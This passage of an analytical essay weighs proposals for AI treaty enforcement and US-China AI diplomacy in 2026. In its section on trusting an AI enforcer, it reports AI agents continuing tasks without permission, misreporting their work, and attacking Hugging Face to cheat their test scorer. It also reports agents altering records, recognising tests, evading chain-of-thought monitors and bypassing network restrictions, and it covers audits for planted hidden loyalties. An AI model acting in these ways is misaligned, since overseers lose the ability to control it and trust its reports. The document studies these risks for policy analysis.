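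Another critic, Vitalik Buterin (2025), objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everyone else's abilities do not improve. If other people's defences improved too, Consensus-1 might be unable to overpower them. Kokotajlo replied that AIs would be developing those defences and could sabotage the work if every superintelligence were misaligned. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an AI that people could trust, though he thinks this unlikely. He also challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario and predicted that it would run into a series of problems.

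That challenge is reasonable, and it applies to anyone who thinks many parties can continue to share enforcement. But Kokotajlo himself does not think a single dominant AI is the only option. He wants governments to coordinate on AI through something that would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one, and he thinks this could be reasonably likely to work even if attack is generally easier than defence. This arrangement would at most be a singleton in the broad sense.

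There does not seem to be an equally detailed scenario in which rivals enforce AI agreements on one another for decades. In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, AI models played four leading AI companies, and the race ended with several winners and a world divided into blocs along national lines. But the simulation covered competition between companies rather than treaty enforcement, and its author wanted to run it over a longer period. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes five futures that differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. That variation is useful, although many countries could develop AI while only one held decisive force.

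The spring of 2028 in Veld's story would be a good starting point for a plural scenario, when auditors can check what servers are doing and few of the new chips exist. The powers could cancel Consensus-1 but keep inspecting one another. The writer would have to decide what happens when inspectors find a hidden data centre, and whether the other powers can act before its owner becomes too strong to punish.

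## What current AI systems show about trusting an AI enforcer

The scenarios assume that someone can build an AI that enforces a treaty no matter what anyone later orders it to do. The convergence argument also depends on this, because rivals would be unlikely to hand weapons to an AI without good reason to think it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that write software and look for security flaws. Developers and outside testers studied these agents in detail in 2026.

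### Staying within authorised limits

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to trade persistence against staying within bounds. The designers of a treaty enforcer would face the same trade-off, because the enforcer would have to persist when governments obstructed it but stop at the limits of its mandate.

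A more serious failure occurred in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The non-profit evaluator METR investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, mainly to learn how to fool the system that scored their tests. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined partly because they expected it to help them cheat and partly from a general inclination to help their "peers".

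About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model. An enforcer made of many copies of one system might avoid conflict among its own soldiers, but in this incident the copies did little to restrain one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

Newer models are better at respecting limits on some tests but not others. The table compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the last from Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

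| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or block | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted in a hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software suppliers | UK AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |

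The fourth row, from a government institute that built its own test, is less reassuring than the first three, which alone would lead a rival to conclude that the problem was nearly solved. In an earlier version of the test, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Clear prohibitions therefore help a great deal, but an enforcer would often have to act in situations its treaty did not cover.

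Failures were much rarer in ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra redo the final step of 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, and flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of them. That rate is about half Sol's, but it still implies a 47% chance of at least one such flag in 1,000 tasks if the failures are independent. People might be unable to undo an enforcer's mistakes, though they can usually undo a coding assistant's.

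### Whether tests predict behaviour

Rivals would have to judge an enforcer by tests, but AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

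The trend also appears at Anthropic, another leading developer. The company examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model and found that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

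AI models can behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

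Whether a model respected the warning depended on what it thought the test was for. Models that guessed correctly respected it 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions did so only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately. Still, the study suggests that tests could make a trustworthy enforcer look dangerous, and so prevent a good agreement, as well as make a dangerous enforcer look trustworthy.

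Suppose an AI passes 1,000 tests without a violation. If the tests resemble real use, inspectors can be 95% confident that it breaks the rules less than 0.3% of the time. If the AI recognised half of them as tests, and inspectors count only the other half, that limit rises to 0.6%. This might be tolerable if the AI recognised tests at random, but the most important tests are probably the easiest to recognise, because inspectors cannot hand over a real arsenal to see whether the AI would use it to seize power.

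Inspectors can also have a second AI search for signs of misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that models such as Astra write out. OpenAI found this less informative for Astra than for Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and left out evidence that a monitor would need. Astra was also much better at controlling its chain of thought. When the two models' chains of thought were of a similar, moderate length, Astra followed instructions about what to write in them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI warned that if later models showed similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misconduct.

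Monitors did much better when they could see the AI's actions too. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, a monitor built for that test and given the full record caught almost all of it. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as an emergency. The tests measured Astra's ability to evade monitoring when told to, so they don't show how often it would choose to do so.

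The decline does not seem to have stopped. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's November blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and better evasion of chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Developers could choose designs that are easier to monitor, and Fortune (2026) reports that Kokotajlo has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. Rivals could write such a standard into a treaty, but if such designs turned out to be less capable, an enforcer built to the standard might fall behind the systems it had to police.

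### Detecting a planted loyalty

An enforcer could pass every test and still be secretly loyal to the country that trained it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an automated investigator could find hidden behaviours in AI models. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

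The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told there was a behaviour to find and could make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time through conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

Success rates varied widely between models. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time when a model had learned its behaviour from documents. When a model had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confessing, the tool was little better than conversation. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped somewhat with the easiest group of models, but not with those that had learned from examples. A government planting a loyalty in a model would presumably choose whichever method was hardest to detect.

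Repeating an audit may not help much either, because if some models are harder to audit than others, repeated audits will tend to miss the same ones. Three audits, each with a 58% success rate, would together miss only about 7% of planted behaviours if their failures were independent.

These figures could understate or overstate how well rivals would detect sabotage in a treaty's AI enforcer. Haiku is a small model, and rivals could use much stronger investigators. But a saboteur could plant a behaviour that appeared only in a rare crisis, whereas some of these behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary conversation. Because every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, it also does not measure false alarms on honest models, which could lead a rival to wrongly allege sabotage and wreck a treaty.

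Better access to a model can help auditors find its hidden objective. In a blind auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights or training data.

The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of AI misbehaviour to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. Rivals who feared leaks might find it hard to grant this access. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained records that the agents had altered.

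### How much certainty a deal needs

Proponents can accept all of this, because they think a deal only has to be better than the alternative. In the earlier territory example, war was worth 0.5 to A, and a split halfway through the acceptable range would give it 0.6. If a sabotaged enforcer would leave A with nothing, A should still sign as long as it thinks the chance of sabotage is below one in six.

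Even an imperfect audit could therefore persuade a party to sign. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 20% chance that B has planted a loyalty in the enforcer, which is too high for A to sign. If an audit would catch 58% of planted loyalties and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9.5%, and A signs. If war were worth only 0.3 to A, A would accept a chance of sabotage of up to 50%. But a party that accepts such a high risk is desperate, and its enforcer is far from a strong guarantee.

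The result also depends on how bad betrayal would be. If A thought that, compared with getting nothing, permanent subjugation was as bad as getting the whole territory was good, it would accept only about a 6% risk of betrayal, and the same clean audit would not satisfy it. A weaker enforcer could do less damage if it betrayed A, so A could trust it on weaker evidence.

Another reply is that more capable AIs may inspect one another better than people can. OpenAI already gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for faults, and Infobae reports that they have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But greater capability also helps the AI being inspected, and OpenAI found that each generation was better at recognising tests. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it relied heavily on AI analysts, which it found were often unreliable.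 One analyst reviewed a plainly deceptive action without pointing out the deception, although METR saw no sign that the omission was deliberate. It is unclear whether inspectors or the systems they inspect will improve faster.

Developers may also fix the present failures. Astra's improvements over Sol were large, and OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 in its own tests before release. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI to be low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. But progress is not steady, since OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 only weeks after reporting that GPT-6 was its best-aligned model. Rivals would also have to verify any fix, using tests that the AI might recognise as tests.

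### One enforcer or several

People contained the failures of 2026 because they still controlled things that the AIs did not. Hugging Face cut the agents off from its systems. Mint reports that an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September. A monitoring system alerted the company within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Doubts about whether an AI will follow its rules therefore count most heavily against giving one AI power that nobody can take back.

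Faults in current AI systems also count against decentralised schemes in which each side relies on its own AI, because both AIs would have to obey the treaty. If each of two national AIs has an independent 5% chance of a serious fault, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one is faulty, but only a 0.25% chance that both are. Two enforcers are therefore more likely than one to produce a violation or a false accusation, but a sound one may be able to stop a faulty one, unless the faulty one can gain a decisive advantage before anyone reacts.

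It also shrinks if both AIs have the same fault. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included two different OpenAI models, so a difference in model did not stop them from cooperating. Rivals could reduce this risk by building their systems separately, but the systems might then vary widely in quality. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the company Gray Swan, the rate at which models cheated to get a high score ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A country with a reliable AI would still have to worry that its rival's AI was unreliable.

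Rivals could avoid some of these problems by using AI only to detect violations and leaving governments to decide on punishment. They could also check the AI's findings against evidence that does not depend on trusting any AI, such as physical inspections of chips. People would then have a chance to investigate a mistaken accusation before anyone used force. But these steps would delay enforcement, which the parties could not risk where a violation would quickly be decisive.

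## Treaty proposals and who would hold the power to punish

Proposed agreements on AI seldom include a single armed enforcer. Some would build restraint into each country's own AI systems, and others would have countries inspect one another and retaliate against any that cheat. The most far-reaching proposal would put most of the world's advanced AI chips under a joint body, but the body's members could shut it down.

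| Proposal | What others check, and how | Who responds to a violation | Can a party leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following agents | Whether a state's AI agents will refuse to breach a treaty, by examining the agents | The agents, by refusing | Only if the state can retrain them |
| American restraint | Whether the United States could and would destroy a rival, from its promises, institutions and AI systems | Voters and other governments | Yes, unless it has given up the capability |
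| MIRI's draft treaty | The size of training runs and the location of chips, by tracking and inspection | Member states, by sanctions and ultimately force | It would face the same measures as any outsider |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals' AI progress, by espionage | Any state that feels threatened | There is no treaty to leave |
| Plan A | The location and use of nearly all AI chips, by audits and monitoring devices | The rival, by destroying chips installed since the deal | Yes, but it loses those chips |
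| Multi-sovereign deterrence | AI work in a few shared data centres, by the joint body and by each member | The joint body, groups of members or, in extreme cases, one state | It would lose access to the shared chips |

### Restraint without an outside enforcer

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law and AI, concerns AI agents that governments might use for logistics, intelligence or military work. Each agent would obey its government unless an order would breach a designated treaty. For example, if the United States and China agreed not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, an American agent would refuse a commander's order to prepare such an attack, and China would not have to detect or punish a violation.

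Unlike retaliation, refusal doesn't depend on the victim's strength, so it could work even when one side is close to a decisive advantage. But nearly every powerful agent would have to follow the treaty. If a government's AI forces were ten times as strong as its rival's, it could exempt a fifth of them, and that fifth alone would be twice as strong as the rival's forces. The article covers only agents that states deploy, although private companies build the most capable ones.

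One attraction is that inspectors might intrude less. Watching what a government did with the agents every day would risk exposing military secrets, but inspectors could examine the agents beforehand instead. This relies heavily on tests, which current AI systems can often recognise, and on nobody swapping in different agents afterwards.

Someone also has to decide what the treaty means. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out general rules of interpretation, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal. If each country's agents interpreted the treaty for themselves, the two sides might disagree about, for example, whether it allowed a blockade. A tribunal would settle such disputes, but if every agent automatically obeyed its rulings, it could halt either side's forces without having any of its own. A government can ignore an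 ordinary international court, but it could ignore this tribunal only if it kept people or machines that would act without the agents. Control could therefore become quite centralised even if each country kept its own weapons.

A state that can retrain its agents can leave the treaty at any time, perhaps secretly, but without that power it cannot leave at all. The parties could compromise by requiring the agents to keep to the treaty for a year after a government gives notice of withdrawal, and by letting both sides supervise any retraining.

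*Demonstrating Restraint* describes two ways the United States could reassure rivals on its own. It could send costly signals, which reveal or change its incentives, or give "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make destroying a rival very difficult or impossible.

Signals are weak because an aggressive government could send the same ones, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and then break its word. Even if today's president were sincere and each successor had only a 10% chance of being willing to destroy a rival, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the next five would be willing to.

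The United States could already write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave, or change the rules on who may use powerful AI and who may start a war. A later government could reverse most of these measures. The paper's more speculative ideas include escrow and capabilities that degrade automatically. Government promises would probably have to cover companies as well, because rivals may not distinguish between companies and the state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

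*Demonstrating Restraint* responds to the possible objection that all this is an unnecessary concession to adversaries. It argues that a preventive war would be extremely costly for the United States even if the country won, and that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the Cold War. The paper acknowledges that restraint is hardest to make credible if everyone is certain that only the United States will get powerful AI, but suggests that a combination of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might still be enough.

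If the United States had a decisive advantage, it would be a singleton in the narrow sense even if it declined to use that advantage. Its rivals would be safer than if it were aggressive, but their safety would depend on American self-control. A foreclosure guarantee would keep hard power divided only if it removed the advantage.

### Inspection backed by national retaliation

Proposed treaties that rely on inspection usually start by tracking chips, because the largest AI systems need many thousands of advanced chips and few factories can make them. The parties could give each chip an identity number, follow it from the factory to a data centre, and record it in a shared register. Inspectors could count the chips on site and look for undeclared ones using satellite images, electricity readings and purchase records.

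Finding a chip doesn't reveal what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways to check, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each method had only a 40% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a violation would escape all six less than 5% of the time. Much of this technology still has to be built and tested against determined cheats, and whistleblower programmes would work better in some countries than in others.

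A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims to halt progress towards superintelligence by limiting both chips and their use. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, far fewer than leading models need. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that during training, so a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the banned amount. Anyone trying to cheat would have to combine many such clusters or find much better algorithms.

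Under MIRI's proposed treaty, members would respond to violations with sanctions first, and with sabotage or force as a last resort. They would have the same reason to stop a dangerous project outside the treaty, so a country would gain little freedom to race by leaving. The United States and China could still check and punish each other, so enforcement between them would be decentralised. To a small country, though, a coalition led by both would look much like a single supreme enforcer. MIRI's researchers admit that the treaty creates some routes to authoritarian abuse, could leak sensitive information and would give up America's lead in AI, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

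*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It predicts that states would sabotage any rival AI project that threatened their survival. They would learn of such projects through espionage and start with measures such as cyberattacks, but might go as far as missile strikes on data centres and power plants. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It suggests making this deterrence more stable by keeping AI facilities vulnerable and perhaps installing jointly controlled off-switches.

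Nobody holds central power under this scheme, and states are meant to act before anyone gains a decisive advantage. But each state has to judge from incomplete intelligence when a rival is getting too close. It may start a needless war if it acts too soon, or find that sabotage is no longer possible if it waits too long. Intelligence agencies can badly misjudge even a large secret programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while running a weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people, and Western agencies learned its scale only from defectors. Automated AI research might need far fewer people, leaving fewer potential defectors.

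Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended this approach in 2025, claiming that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* also objects that the two ignore what a state could do to earn that trust.

#### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a middle course called Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI develops quickly in the early 2030s and then pauses at the level of human geniuses while researchers work on alignment. Millions of genius-level AIs follow.

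The two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips, using audited sites called "whitesites". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that proponents consider this feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. Monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did so, with no single global regulator.

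If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the chips the other had installed since signing it. Each might hold kill switches for the other's chips, or build its new data centres where the other could easily reach them. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that an attack on a data centre would not hit either country's own territory. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

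Under this exit mechanism, a country can leave but cannot keep the chips it gained under the deal, so the two sides return to roughly the balance they started with. The mechanism also punishes cheating much faster than sanctions would, which makes it harder for a cheat to reach a decisive advantage before being punished. But hidden chips become more valuable if the deal collapses.

Suppose each side had 10 units of computing power when it signed and now has 100. One side has also hidden another 3, so inspectors can see about 98.5% of the total. While the deal lasts, the cheating side has a 3% lead, 103 to 100. If the deal collapses and each side destroys the other's new chips, that becomes a 30% lead, 13 to 10, so the cheating side might deliberately provoke the collapse. Proponents argue that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the monitored projects, which is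 a good argument only until both sides switch those projects off. Kill switches also can't erase what either side has learned since signing.

Better algorithms make hidden chips even more dangerous. Training methods have recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, it would take less than four years for 1.5% of the world's chips to match what all of them can do today. If the parties slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take just over ten years.

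Plan A therefore tries to slow algorithmic research as well as track chips. One critic wants to go further by penalising researchers who share new discoveries and by stationing American and Chinese researchers in each other's laboratories. One of Plan A's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though he was open to them if political support emerged. Another problem with the critic's version is that if both governments learned of an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on a few chips, each could secretly run it.

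A covert superintelligence might also gain power faster under Plan A than under MIRI's treaty. Plan A allows a lot of computing power and automation, which the system might seize. Under MIRI's treaty, it would probably have to build robots and factories first, and other countries might see them in time to respond.

Supporters call Plan A's verification "trustless", but Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule. According to the secondary account of the plan, the verification technology would take one or two years to develop. Both the assessment and this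 estimate could be right if governments suddenly prioritized the work, but a deal signed in a hurry might have to begin without the technology.

Others doubt that China would comply. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It says American law would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not. This is a strong objection to a treaty that each country enforces only at home, but a weaker one to Plan A, where each side inspects the other and can destroy the other's chips without going to court. It is still a reason not to rely much on Chinese whistleblowers.

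The plan's least settled question may be who would hold power once superintelligence exists. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes only half a deal, because it explains in detail how to make computing power visible but includes no decision procedures. By 2040, the two governments would have to agree on what a superintelligence should do and who could shut it down. Kill switches let each side hurt the other, but they do not determine whom a superintelligence obeys.

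Timing is also a problem, because the plan assumes that in about ten years people will be able to build computing power that nobody can track. If those years start around 2030, mutual inspection will be weakening just as the two countries build the most dangerous system. Each country could build its own and keep an off switch for the other's. Hard power would then stay divided as long as neither system could disable the switch. If they built one together and gave it control of force, Plan A would lead to a single enforcer after ten years without one.

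### A joint body that its members can shut down

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence argues that inspection and equal AI capabilities are not enough. Even if two countries had equally good AI, each would fear falling behind in automating its economy, and could quickly turn robots and factories to military use. The proposal would therefore move most of the world's advanced computing power into a few secure facilities under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would coordinate AI development there and refuse access to anyone who broke the rules. At first, it would make decisions in the same way as the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner.

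To stop the organisation from becoming tyrannical, member states would monitor it and one another. They could shut down dangerous work with collective off-switches, and in extreme cases one state could intervene alone. If any state can act alone, one will probably stop a real abuse, but one may also react to a false alarm. Requiring several states to agree would reduce the harm from false alarms, but the members might then fail to act when they should.

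Suppose the organisation has ten members, each of which decides independently whether to intervene.

| Chance that each member wants to intervene | At least one does | At least three do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a false alarm) | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

If members are fairly willing to act against real abuses, a switch that needs three of them is much better than letting any member intervene alone. It almost eliminates false alarms and still works against real abuses 95% of the time. But if each member is only 10% likely to act, the switch is nearly useless. Members might well become that reluctant if their economies depended on the organisation's AI, since switching it off would hurt them too. In practice, members would not decide independently, and one forged intelligence report could fool several at once.

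Of the six proposals, this one gives the most power to a single body. When AI does much of the work of scientists, spies and soldiers, whoever controls most advanced computing power comes close to controlling hard power. If anyone approached a decisive advantage under this arrangement, it would probably be the organisation. Its members could then restrain it only with tools that did not depend on its AI, such as soldiers stationed at its facilities or physical control of the facilities' electricity supply. The arrangement would be at most a singleton in the broad sense while those tools worked, but if they failed, it could become one in the narrow sense without any change to the treaty.

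Leaving would be difficult because a departing member would lose access to the shared chips, and the others might treat any large replacement supply as a threat. The proposal also allows countries to be pressured into joining. France, Britain and the EU could form an early coalition and announce in advance which kinds of AI development they would act to stop. The proposal's author thinks such warnings would persuade other countries that refusing to cooperate was self-defeating. But countries that joined under threat might not help maintain the organisation once they were strong enough to leave, and threatening a nuclear power could cause the crisis the threat was meant to prevent.

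### How far diplomacy has come

Real negotiations are much less ambitious. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments announced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), described almost the same arrangement, but the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

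US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in September, and the governments set the next for 27 November, as the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. The aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice for testing advanced models before release, Bessent said, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

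In bargaining theory terms, the dialogue mainly addresses a lack of information. A quick warning that an AI had escaped its developers could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The dialogue does little about the commitment problem, because neither side has to give up anything it might later want back. Even the warning system was still vague in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

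Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control and did not mention specific limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in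 charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

Compliance would be difficult to verify. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Each side would have to inspect the other's command systems, which militaries are especially reluctant to reveal.

Competition over chips continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users could rent abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to develop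 its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, chip tracking will depend more on access to Chinese factories. An agreement to track chips would therefore be easier to check if the two countries made it before their supply chains separated completely.

Military contacts were also growing. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that US and Chinese officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. They were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress was slow. Days before another planned meeting between Trump and Xi in December, the Pentagon's top policy official, Elbridge Colby, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China but insisted on a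 favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific.

Neither government has shown any sign of accepting an authority above it. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The understanding on military AI, if both countries kept to it, would also rule out the strongest kind of AI enforcer, one that could start a major military operation to punish a violation without a person involved. An AI could still detect a violation, warn both governments or refuse an unlawful order.
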